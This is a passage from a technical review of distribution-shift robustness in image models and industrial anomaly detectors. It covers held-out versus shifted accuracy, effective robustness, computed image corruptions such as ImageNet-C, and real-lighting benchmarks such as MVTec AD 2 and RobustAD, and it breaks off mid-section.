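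*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) notes that developers of large image models have also often found little effect when they checked their test sets for overlap with the training data. The overlaps they reported ranged from below 1% to 21.5%. Frames from a moving camera are closer to the factory case. In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024), researchers deliberately moved images between the training and test sets of a clean split, and leakage of 10–20% sharply raised measured performance.

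Near-duplicates can inflate held-out scores unevenly and bring them closer together, which is a bigger problem than adding the same amount to every model's score. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of splitting wildlife photographs, which automatic cameras take in bursts. When photographs from the same burst appeared in both the training and held-out sets, models that started from pretrained networks had similarly high held-out scores but very different scores on photographs from new cameras. The two scores were much more closely related when the photographs were split by date. The researchers changed some training settings between the experiments, but they are confident that the split was the main cause.

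In the P and Q example, suppose the ten steamy held-out images come from the same plume as some steamy training images, and P errs on only 5% of them. P's held-out error then falls to 1.04%, but the steamy test images no longer measure its error in fresh steam, which is still 20%.

Duplicates within the test set cause a different problem. Miller and colleagues built test sets of 10,000 images by altering a smaller set of originals many times. Accuracy on shifted data followed held-out accuracy closely when each class had 100 or more originals, but poorly when it had one or two. Likewise, a thousand images of 50 brackets carry much less information than a standard error of 0.34 points suggests.

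### Equal scores, different models

Even a clean split with plenty of images may not determine how a model behaves in steam. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models with equally good held-out performance from the same data, just as a system of equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. Which model the developer gets may depend on the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training images.

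Two rules show how this could happen on the bracket line, where sound metal normally has a pixel value of 120 and a scratch 90. One rule flags any pixel below 105. The other flags any pixel at least 15 levels darker than a neighbour. Both find every scratch in regular light and have perfect held-out scores. If the lamp fades by 20%, sound metal drops below 105 and the first rule rejects every part, while the second still works. Moderate steam raises the scratch above 105, so the first rule misses it, but leaves enough contrast for the second to find it. At the edge of a sunbeam, the second rule rejects a good part and the first passes it. A developer could not tell which rule the network has learned from any amount of regular-light data.

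In a *structural conflict*, unlike in underspecification, a model can achieve the best possible held-out score only by using a feature that fails in use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so any model that maximised the held-out score would use them. Identically trained models should all fail in much the same way in a structural conflict, whereas under underspecification they fail differently, and one of them may not fail at all. D'Amour and colleagues found such variation in every application they studied, including computer vision and medical imaging.

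Miller and colleagues saw an extreme case on Camelyon17, a set of images of lymph-node tissue that may contain breast cancer. The shifted set came from a hospital whose staining and imaging differed from those in the training data. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, shifted accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. Augmenting the training images with colour changes designed to mimic the differences between hospitals added information the images lacked. It reduced the spread and raised average shifted accuracy.

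D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which test particular behaviours directly. A developer can score each condition separately, test on a shifted set, or change one thing in an image and check whether the model's output changes. The last kind would tell the two bracket rules apart by using photographs of the same part with and without steam.

### When both scores rise together

P and Q are invented, and thousands of real models have behaved differently. In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported about 100,000 evaluations of more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test images against its accuracy on shifted ones, stretching both axes so that differences near 0% and 100% stay visible. The points often fell close to a straight line. $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.997 for a newly collected version of CIFAR-10,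 0.990 for images with computer-generated fog and 0.984 for satellite images taken later. Models scored lower on the shifted images, but of any two models, the one with the better held-out score nearly always had the better shifted score too. Larger networks, longer training and more images from the same collection moved models along the line but not above it.

Their mathematical model suggests why. Each class is a cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, and a linear classifier separates the two clouds. The shift multiplies the distance between the cloud centres by $\alpha$ and the spread of each cloud by $\gamma$, and also moves the centres in a random direction. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then with many dimensions

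$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{held}}).$$

Dense steam with a transmission of 0.36 would reduce contrast to 36% of its clear-air value. If it left the spread unchanged (a simplification), the slope $\alpha/\gamma$ would be 0.36. A model with 99% accuracy in clear air would then have about 80% in steam, as P does, and one with 98.8% would have about 79%. On this theory, the model that is more accurate in clear air is also more accurate in steam.

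The theorem's prediction does not apply to Q, which scores 94% in steam, because the theorem requires a classifier that is independent of the direction of the shift. Training on regular images alone satisfies that requirement. Adding artificial steam deliberately violates it, since the developer uses knowledge of the shift to change the model. Miller and colleagues simulated a similar violation by adding 50 or 100 training examples from a distribution related to the shifted one. Accuracy on the shifted data rose and held-out accuracy fell, as with Q. The strong correlations describe models whose training contained no information about the shift, so they are not evidence that augmentation is pointless.

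The line also fit poorly for some shifts. $R^2$ was only 0.44 with ordinary random noise, compared with 0.93 for noise that had the same pattern of correlations as the images. This is consistent with the theory, because independent noise in every pixel does not stretch the clouds equally in all directions. Sensor noise in a dim image is also roughly independent from pixel to pixel, so held-out accuracy may be a worse guide to robustness against underexposure than against an even haze. However, these experiments used tiny photographs of animals and vehicles.

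### Effective robustness

A rise in shifted accuracy does not by itself prove that augmentation made a model more robust, since a generally better model would also move up the line. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two effects. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with held-out accuracy $x$ usually reach. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is

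$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{held}}(f)).$$

With only clear images in the held-out set, the line through P gives $\beta(98.8\%) \approx 79\%$. Q reaches 94% in steam, so its effective robustness is about 15 points. Taori and colleagues also define *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes. If Q is P with augmentation added, its relative robustness is 14 points.

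Effective robustness ($\rho$) and the actual change in shifted accuracy can have opposite signs. Some models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. But among ResNet-50 models, this training lowered shifted accuracy by 8.5 points on average. The models with this training did better on shifted data than their low held-out scores predicted, but still worse than the models without it. A factory needs lower production-weighted error, so a high $\rho$ alone doesn't justify installing a model.

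Taori and colleagues applied the measure to 204 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Most techniques meant to improve robustness gave no effective robustness on new, unaltered photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections, which gave several of the better models gains of one or two points. Robustness to computer-generated changes often did not carry over to real ones, which is a serious objection to the P and Q example. Q's error might be 6% with artificial steam but nearer 20% with real steam.

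The measure also needs a reliable baseline. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to 78 standard models, far more than a factory normally trains for one product. A line fitted to three or four models is largely guesswork. Researchers still remove the effect of ordinary accuracy when they compare models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) does this before checking whether language models that do well on one shifted set also do well on another.

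### Higher held-out accuracy, lower shifted accuracy

Held-out and shifted accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed this on the tissue images in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained only the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks, for one to ten passes through the data and with different random seeds. Within nearly every network, further training slightly raised held-out accuracy and lowered accuracy on images from the new hospital. The trade-off was much clearer when they used a method that forces models to use different features. They also found inverse relations of varying strength on four of five other datasets.

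The cause is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but misleads elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that has seen cows mostly on grass and may take any animal on grass for a cow. On the bracket line, somebody might have photographed most of the defective parts in a week when the lamp was weak. A classifier that treats a dark image as a sign of a defect would then do better on a random held-out split but worse after the lamp is replaced. Teney and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that adding such a feature can lower the error on held-out data while raising it on shifted data.

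Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the pattern because of the models they chose. When the team kept only the fully trained models and pooled all ten networks in one plot, the falling trends merged into a vertical line. A developer who stops training at the best held-out score discards the models that would have revealed the problem. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how often inverse relations occur. They also offer only an informal ordering by size of shift: small shifts let both scores rise together, larger ones weaken or reverse the relation, and in extreme shifts no model does well.

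Wrong labels can have a similar effect. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that label noise together with features irrelevant to the task can make the correlation negative. Factory data has both, since inspectors disagree about faint marks and images show a lot of the belt and fixture.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has moved from whether the straight line exists to what the shifted test sets contain. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks lack harmful changes in spurious features. Relying on a shortcut doesn't lower a model's score on such a benchmark, so the usual rise in both scores is not evidence that shortcuts are safe.

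A second explanation follows from the weighted average. Suppose one model beats another by 2 points in dim light and loses by 4 in steam. If 80% of a shifted set is dim and 20% steamy, the first model comes out 0.8 points ahead, and the average hides its weakness in steam. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found groups of related images inside standard shifted sets for which the usual correlation does not hold. Because their method searches for such groups, it shows that they exist but gives a poor estimate of how common they would be in a factory. A factory that already knows its conditions can score models separately under each one.

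Some recent results are more favorable to held-out scores. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 between accuracy on the standard ImageNet test images and accuracy on a newly collected set of similar photographs. For sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult photographs, the correlation was about 0.6. Factory images taken in a new week under the same lamp probably resemble the first case. Images affected by steam or a changed camera angle may be closer to the second, although none of these studies tested factory images.

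Estimating accuracy on shifted images without labels doesn't avoid the problem. One method bases the estimate on how often two models agree on the new images. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that, when spurious features are present, agreement follows a curve above the true accuracy, so the estimate would be too high. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting performance under shift and found that current ones fail when groups of images differ in a strong spurious feature.

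### When a held-out score is a fair proxy

A held-out score is a fair estimate of production error when conditions occur in similar proportions in the held-out set and in production, or when the model errs about equally often in every condition. Either case also requires that no near-duplicates cross the split between training and test data, and that the test set contain enough distinct parts. If a share $u$ of production runs under conditions that the held-out set lacks, and the other conditions keep their relative proportions, production error lies between $(1-u)R_{\text{held}}$ and $(1-u)R_{\text{held}} + u$, where $R_{\text{held}}$ is the held-out error. With a held-out error of 1%, the upper limit is 2.98% for $u = 2\%$ but 15.85% for $u = 15\%$, which is too loose to be useful.

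The held-out score can be a good guide for choosing between models even when it is a bad estimate of accuracy under the shift, provided the shift is mild and the models differ only in size, architecture or length of training. An engineer comparing a small and a large network trained on the same regular images can reasonably start with this score. It can't be used to decide whether to add steam augmentation, because the augmentation helps almost entirely on images that the held-out set doesn't contain.

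## Tests that alter existing images by computer

Collecting enough steamy images to test steam augmentation may take a whole winter. A developer can make substitutes in minutes by altering the labelled images already in the test set. Tests on altered images measure sensitivity to one change at a time precisely, but it is harder to establish whether the results apply in the factory.

### How the test works

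Suppose a factory has 500 labelled test images of brackets. Software multiplies every pixel value by 0.8 to imitate a lamp that has lost a fifth of its output, and each image keeps its label. The developer runs the same model, with the same threshold, on the original and darkened images and compares the error rates. Repeating the test with factors of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 shows how the error rate changes as the lamp dims. If it starts to climb at 0.7, the plant can provisionally set 70% of original output as the limit for replacing the lamp.

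Lowering the contrast moves every pixel value towards the image's mean, and blurring replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. Software can also add random noise, darken a region to imitate a shadow, or blend in pale grey to imitate haze.

Each altered image differs from its original only in the alteration, so only the alteration can explain a change in the score. Wang and colleagues point out that most other tests of generalisation lack this strict one-to-one match. Matching also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a model misjudges 10 of 500 original images and 22 of the same images after darkening, with 13 newly wrong and one newly right. The error rate has risen by 2.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.7 points. With two unrelated sets of 500 images, the standard error would be about 1.1 points.

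Altering existing images is an easy way to enlarge a test set. In *Snap, Segment, Deploy*, Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied ten changes, each at one moderate strength, to 196 photographs of gearbox parts. The resulting test set has 2,156 images but still shows only 196 scenes.

### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard form of the test in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of change, which they call corruptions, to ImageNet's validation images at five strengths each. The corruptions are grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy compression. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, has 75 altered versions of every image.

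Fog hides more than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hardest corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a baseline, the older network AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}$ is a model's error rate under corruption $c$ at strength $s$, its corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

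A second version, relative corruption error, first subtracts each model's error on unaltered images. Suppose a new model's error rises from 10% to 30% under fog and the baseline's rises from 40% to 60%. The new model's corruption error is 50%, but its relative corruption error is 100%, because fog added 20 percentage points to both models' error. Hendrycks and Dietterich found roughly this pattern between AlexNet and the newer ResNet networks, which made fewer errors on altered images mainly because they made fewer errors on all images.

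In 2024 the VAND 2.0 challenge, a competition for anomaly detectors, brought this kind of test to MVTec AD.

### Eight anomaly detectors under computed and real changes

Baitieva and colleagues tested eight anomaly detectors on both computer-altered images and photographs taken under changed conditions. The altered images came from twelve product categories in three datasets (VAD, BTAD and a selection from Real-IAD). The researchers used seven changes in three groups: blur and noise to represent camera quality, colour changes and shadows to represent lighting, and small rotations, crops and perspective changes to represent camera position. They applied one or two randomly chosen changes from different groups to each test image and averaged the results of three such draws.

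The photographs came from AeBAD, a dataset of aero-engine blades with real changes of background, lighting and camera angle. The table gives image AUROC in percent.

| Detector | Three datasets, original | Three datasets, altered | AeBAD, regular | AeBAD, real changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| MMR | 91.2 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 81.8 |
| Reverse Distillation | 90.7 | 48.6 | 80.7 | 77.0 |
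| CSFlow | 87.9 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 56.3 |
| MSFlow | 87.9 | 53.6 | 62.2 | 50.7 |
| GLASS | 86.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 |
| SimpleNet | 80.7 | 56.5 | 60.4 | 52.1 |
| DRAEM | 77.6 | 52.4 | 59.6 | 54.8 |

Reverse Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's features on good parts and treats poor reproduction as a sign of a defect. It ranked last of eight detectors on the altered images but second of eight under AeBAD's real changes.

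The evidence that detector rankings fail to transfer from altered images to real changes comes largely from one method, Reverse Distillation. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.33 between the altered and real-change columns for all eight detectors, but 0.79 without Reverse Distillation. Neither figure is precise, because there are so few detectors.

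Measured by *relative drop*, the fall in score divided by the original score, PatchCore was steadier than Reverse Distillation in both experiments, even though it scored lower on AeBAD. PatchCore lost 19% of its score under computed changes and 2% under real ones, while Reverse Distillation lost 46% and 5%.

### Why the two experiments may disagree

Differences between products alone can greatly change the result. Under the same computed alterations, PatchCore's score fell by 7.7 points on BTAD, where some defects are unusually large, and by 25.5 points on the Real-IAD products, where many are small.

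Baitieva and colleagues suspect that PatchCore does better under shift because it ignores the first layer of its pretrained network, which Reverse Distillation uses. Early layers respond to fine texture, which noise and blur alter. Noise and blur are not among AeBAD's deliberate variations, which could explain why Reverse Distillation held up on that dataset.

The scoring may matter as much. On AeBAD the researchers scored each kind of change separately and averaged the results, so a lighting change that raised all scores equally would have cost nothing. In the computed test, good and defective images with different random changes competed in one ranking. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\delta$ apart, then

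$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

An AUROC of 90.7% corresponds to a gap of $1.87\sigma$. If the random changes triple the spread but defects still add as much to the score as before, AUROC falls to 67%. It approaches 50% as the spread grows, and Reverse Distillation ended up at about that level. At a threshold that missed 2% of defects, this detector passed 44.7% of good parts in the original images and 2.0% in the altered ones, the same share that random scores would pass.

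The computed changes reduced performance most in locating defects. PatchCore's AU-PRO fell from 84.5% to 29.9% under these changes, but only from 83.2% to 82.1% on AeBAD. Rotating or cropping an image moves the defect, so the outline that marks it must be moved too, but Baitieva and colleagues do not mention doing this. If the outlines were not moved, the test counted some correctly located defects as errors.

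### When the augmentation resembles the test

A model can also do well on a computed test because its training included something similar. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a case of this in *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*. They applied four ImageNet-C changes at the highest strength to MVTec AD and Real-IAD and compared ten methods. Under the contrast change on MVTec AD, GNL reached 86.5% AUROC and their own method, RoDA, reached 84.5%. No other method exceeded 71.5%.

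Liao and colleagues attributed GNL's result to AutoContrast, an augmentation in its training that stretches an image's pixel values to fill the available range. GNL is built on Reverse Distillation, so comparing the two gives a rough check of this explanation. GNL scored 24.5 points higher than Reverse Distillation under the contrast change and between 5 and 7 points higher under noise, blur and brightness changes, which fits the explanation well. On Real-IAD, however, the contrast gain was only 4.7 points, so AutoContrast does not help equally on every product. Training GNL without AutoContrast would be a more direct check.

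RoDA also had an advantage, because it adapts to a fifth of the altered images, without their labels, before the researchers score it on the rest. It therefore received actual examples of the contrast change, whereas GNL's training gave it some information about that change.

Leaving the exact test change out of training doesn't solve the problem, because other training changes can produce similar images. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained some models with only geometric changes, overlaying several versions of each image. These models did much better under motion blur, even though their training didn't include it, because overlaid copies of a shifted image look like a blur.

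To measure such similarity, the researchers passed images through a trained network before and after a change and averaged the difference in its features. If $f(a)$ is this average for an augmentation $a$ and $\bar f_c$ is the average for a corruption $c$, the *minimal sample distance* is

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \lVert f(a) - \bar f_c \rVert,$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the augmentations used in training. The minimum matters because a few similar examples are enough. When the researchers mixed the test corruption itself into training, error under it stayed low until its share was almost zero.

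One study compared 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations on CIFAR-10. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between error and the augmentations' distance from the corruption was above 0.6, so augmentations closer to a corruption usually led to fewer errors on it. Brightness was an exception, which matters for factories because a fading lamp is one of the most likely changes there.

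Mintun and colleagues then built a second set of corruptions, as unlike those in ImageNet-C as possible but about equally hard for an ordinary model. The table shows error rates in percent for some of the models they trained.

| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |

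On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, improved on standard augmentation by 8.8 points, and AugMix, a much broader mixture of augmentations, improved on it by 8.9. On the new corruptions, these gains fell to 1.1 points for Patch Gaussian and 5.3 for AugMix. Every special augmentation scheme tested made more errors on the new set than on ImageNet-C. Models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no such pattern, so it is unlikely that the new set was simply harder.

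Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting types of image alteration into training, validation and test groups, as developers already do with images. If a factory trains a model on computer-generated haze to prepare it for steam, haze from the same program is a poor test, even with new random settings, because the model may have learned that program's haze in particular. Such a test can still catch a programming mistake or show that training has failed altogether.

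### Labels that no longer fit the image

Keeping the original label after altering an image assumes that the defect is still visible. If a pinhole is one pixel wide and 30 grey levels darker than the metal around it, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels leaves it about half a level darker, and rounding to whole numbers may remove even that. The image is then still labelled "defective" although it shows no visible defect.

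De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, state the general rule for image search: if a change destroys what the label describes, the failure can't be blamed on the model, and if the change is too weak, the test is trivial. Inspection is harder than search because a defect may occupy only a few dozen pixels, so a blur that leaves a dog filling half the picture recognizable could erase the defect.

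If an alteration removes the defect from 20% of defective images, even a perfect detector cannot tell those images from normal ones, so its AUROC cannot exceed about 90%. A developer who does not check the images will mistake the missing 10 points for a weakness of the detector.

Cropping can cause the same problem. In the experiment by Baitieva and colleagues, a crop could remove up to a fifth of the image, along with any defect near the edge. They had banned centre-cropping from the rest of their benchmark for this reason. If all their random choices were equally likely, about one in six altered images was cropped.

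Very strong contrast changes are also suspect. On Real-IAD, PatchCore's AUROC under the contrast change was 49.7%, and the best method's was 62.3%. Liao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the defects being hard to see. AUROC can't show whether the detectors missed visible defects or the alteration hid them.

The opposite error affects good parts. A small shadow added by computer may look exactly like an oil stain, and it is then reasonable to reject the part based on the image.

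Inspectors can check for both problems by judging a sample of altered images without seeing the originals. The strength of alteration at which they stop finding the defects is a sensible upper limit for comparing models. Testing with stronger alterations is still useful to the factory because a defective part that passes inspection behind thick steam is still a missed defect, though the remedy is then a better view of the part.

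### What pixel operations leave out

Software alters an image after the camera has added its noise. In a factory, a fading lamp, an unfocused lens or steam changes the light before it reaches the sensor. This difference in order can make a test made with software far too easy.

The bracket's scratch has a contrast of 30 grey levels, or 7.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. Dividing all pixel values by four reduces the contrast and the noise equally, so the ratio stays at 7.5. Cutting the real exposure time to a quarter reduces only the contrast. The table compares the ratios for three changes, assuming that sensor noise stays at 4 levels and ignoring rounding. In the blur row, the blur has a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, and the scratch is long and one pixel wide.

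| Change | Computed from a good image | Real change before the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the exposure | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Steam with $t = 0.6$ | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Blur | 10.6 | 2.0 |

Computed blur makes the scratch stand out more from the noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels reduces the noise more than it weakens a long line. Adding noise after the alteration corrects much of the error. In the exposure example, adding noise with a standard deviation of about 3.9 levels would bring the total back to 4.

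Other effects depend on information that a single image doesn't contain. When a lamp moves, the bright reflections on a polished edge move too. Brightening or darkening the existing pixels cannot reproduce this, because the reflections' new positions depend on the shape of the surface and the angle of every facet. Simulating a water drop on the lens accurately requires the drop's shape and sometimes parts of the scene outside the original frame.

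Knowing the geometry of the scene helps with some of these effects. Wang and colleagues describe ImageNet-3DCC, a set of corruptions that account for the three-dimensional layout, for example by making fog thicker in front of distant objects. Factories often have computer models of their parts and could use them to calculate new reflections, but they would also need to know how each surface reflects light, including the surface inside a scratch.

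### Choosing the change and its strength

The same strength setting can alter images by different amounts in different tools. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, compared two widely used functions called "Gaussian blur", each with five levels, and found that the levels do not match. Even within one toolkit, the steps between levels are uneven. They recommend naming the cause of each change, such as the environment or the optics, and measuring how much it alters the images.

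One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and altered pixel values. A higher value means a smaller change. Brightening an image by 24 levels and adding noise with a standard deviation of 24 both give about 20.5 decibels, though the first leaves the scratch as clear as before and the second nearly buries it. Painting over a 60-pixel scratch with a contrast of 30 in a 256 × 256 image gives 49 decibels, which looks like almost no change at all. Becker and colleagues accordingly present such measures as descriptions of the change and not as predictions of how hard the task becomes. An inspection test needs a separate measurement around the defect.

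Realism is harder to score. De Silva and colleagues used a model that processes images and text to rate how realistic altered pictures looked. It scored them on nine criteria, including consistent lighting. Simulated weather caused many failures and was still rated fairly realistic, whereas pictures from one family of image generators were rated among the least realistic. The researchers tested each technique at only one strength. A model trained on everyday pictures may also misjudge whether mist around a hot steel billet looks realistic.

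Engineers can instead set limits from what they know about the process. In *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that find screws on used laptops. With advice from industrial partners, they allowed soft-edged patches of colour with a radius of 8 to 80 pixels and a shift of at most 48 levels per colour channel. A search program then looked for the smallest patch that made the detector fail. Depending on the detector, 10.4% to 26.3% of its attempts caused a failure, compared with 1.5% to 9.9% for patches chosen at random.

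These percentages show that a small, local change can be enough to cause an error, which uniform dimming or blur would never reveal. They do not estimate the error rate in use, because the program searches for patches that cause errors, while stray reflections occur by chance. Some of the patches may also be colours that no lamp or stain in the workshop could produce.

Mintun and colleagues suggest looking for simulated changes that closely resemble real ones. A factory could photograph twenty brackets with and without steam, then adjust the density, colour and noise of its simulated steam until the altered clear images match the steamy ones. Twenty pairs are too few to measure an error rate, but they may be enough to show that the simulated steam is too even or too bright.

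## Tests on real parts photographed under changed conditions

Photographing real parts under a different lamp avoids the main weakness of computed changes, because the noise and reflections are real. But somebody has to set up each condition by hand, so the resulting data sets are fairly small and cover only a few kinds of change, mostly lighting.

### The same scene under several lights

The clearest example, MVTec AD 2, covers eight products: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. The training and validation images show only good parts in regular light. A small, labeled public test set includes images in both regular and changed light. The two official test sets are private. The first shows good and defective parts in regular light. The second, the mixed set, shows the same scenes, but MVTec chooses the lighting of each image at random from the four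 to six conditions it photographed for that product.

Both private sets show the same defects in the same positions, so a clearly lower score on the mixed set must come from the lighting.

The mixed set somewhat understates the effect of a lighting change, because some of its images are in regular light. If all conditions are equally likely, regular light makes up between a sixth and a quarter of the set. A detector that loses 10 points on the whole set would then lose about 12 or 13 on the images with changed light. (This is only approximate for segmentation F1, which pools pixels.)

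The labels of both private sets are secret, so Heckler-Kram and colleagues required entrants in their 2025 competition to upload their anomaly maps, both raw and thresholded, and allowed each account two submissions a week. With the labels, a developer could try a hundred thresholds and keep the one that works best in the changed light. A factory can't do this because it doesn't know in advance which parts will be defective.

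Hidden labels don't prevent all tuning. Developers need the images to produce the maps, so they can see what the lighting changes look like and choose augmentation to match. Two submissions a week also give them about a hundred chances a year to tune their methods.

### Seven detectors in regular and mixed light

The table gives segmentation F1 in percent, averaged over the eight products, for the seven baseline detectors that Heckler-Kram and colleagues list. RD++ is an extension of Reverse Distillation. Better detectors exist, such as the winning entry in the 2025 competition, which reached 51.4% on the mixed set.

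| Detector | Regular light | Mixed light | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 | 58.7% |
| RD++ | 19.2 | 16.7 | 13.0% |
| Reverse Distillation | 18.1 | 16.7 | 7.7% |
| SimpleNet | 17.7 | 8.7 | 50.9% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 | 48.1% |
| DSR | 10.9 | 9.5 | 12.8% |
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 | 8.1% |

MSFlow ranks first of seven detectors in regular light and fourth in mixed light. A factory that chose it for its 2.6-point lead over RD++ would have a much worse system once the lighting varied. The invented models P and Q swapped places in the same way, but these results come from real detectors and real lighting.

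A fall in F1 may mean that defects became harder to distinguish, or only that the scores shifted relative to a fixed threshold. Comparing F1 with AU-PRO, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, helps to separate these causes. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) lists AU-PRO up to a false-positive rate of 0.05 for two of the baselines. On 512 × 512 pixel images, EfficientAD's AU-PRO fell from 40.0% in regular light to 25.3% in mixed light, a relative drop of 37%. Its F1 fell by 48%, so a badly placed threshold probably explains only part of the loss. Shifting scores can also affect AU-PRO on a mixed set, because pixels photographed under different lights are ranked together.

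At the same image size, PatchCore's AU-PRO fell from 41.9% in regular light to 35.8% in mixed light, while its lead over EfficientAD grew from 1.9 points to 10.5.

PatchCore's F1 of 3.7% is surprisingly low beside these figures. It means that the lower of precision and recall is between 1.9% and 3.7%, so the detector either missed nearly all the defect pixels or marked far more normal pixels than defective ones. Since its AU-PRO is slightly higher than EfficientAD's, its anomaly maps apparently contain useful information that is lost when a poor threshold is applied, although the F1 results may come from a different image size.

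### When a small relative drop means little

Relative drop divides the fall in score by the score in regular light. By this measure PatchCore, at 8.1%, is more robust than RD++, at 13.0%, but its F1 was already very low in regular light. PatchCore's F1 fell by 0.3 points and that of RD++ by 2.5, and RD++ still scored almost five times as high after the drop.

Dividing by a small score also magnifies rounding error. The published scores are given to one decimal place, so PatchCore's actual relative drop could be anywhere from about 5.5% to 10.7%.

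Relative drop can mislead even when a detector works reasonably well. With images of 256 × 256 pixels, PatchCore's AU-PRO fell from 28.8% in regular light to 26.0% in mixed light, a relative drop of 10%. With 512 × 512 pixels, it scored higher in both kinds of light, but its relative drop was 15%, which makes the larger images look less robust.

Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, so only the part of a score above 50% reflects skill. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, therefore divide the drop in AUROC by the regular score minus 50. They tested detectors of missing or wrongly combined parts on images that they had digitally darkened or shrunk. AnomalyCLIP, which uses no images of the product it inspects, fell from 57.3% to 54.3%. That drop is 5% of its regular score but 41% of the part above 50%.

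The correction for chance also matters for real photographs. On AeBAD, the data set of aero-engine blades, MSFlow's AUROC fell from 62.2% to 50.7%. That is a relative drop of 18%, but since chance is 50%, the detector lost 94% of its performance above chance.

F1 has no fixed chance level, because it depends on how much of the image is defective. If defects covered 1% of the pixels, marking every pixel would give an F1 of about 2.0%. Subtracting that from the scores above would raise PatchCore's relative drop to 17% and that of RD++ to 15%, which reverses their order. The 1% is an assumption, but it shows that a small correction can remove PatchCore's apparent advantage. Whichever formula is used, a factory also needs the shifted score itself, because a detector that falls from 52% to 51.9% AUROC is stable but barely better than chance.

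### RobustAD and its average drop

*Robust AD* (Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer, 2025) covers more kinds of change than MVTec AD 2. Its data set has about 4,400 images of circuit boards, metal car parts and piles of packets. The detector has to find scratches, melted solder and missing components on the boards, and dents, chips and small holes in the metal. For the packets, it has to notice a wrong count, a common check on pharmaceutical packaging machines (*RobustAD Dataset* card).

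Each product has a source set, which supplies the training images and a regular test set, and five or six target sets photographed under changed conditions. All three products have target sets for changed lighting and position. Other target sets vary the scale, background, shadows or the camera's automatic white balance. For the circuit boards, the researchers took photographs in the morning, afternoon and evening.

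Pemula and colleagues summarise robustness with *Average Relative Drop* (ARD), which compares performance on the target sets with performance on the source set. Despite the name, their published values are average falls in percentage points, with any gain counted as zero:

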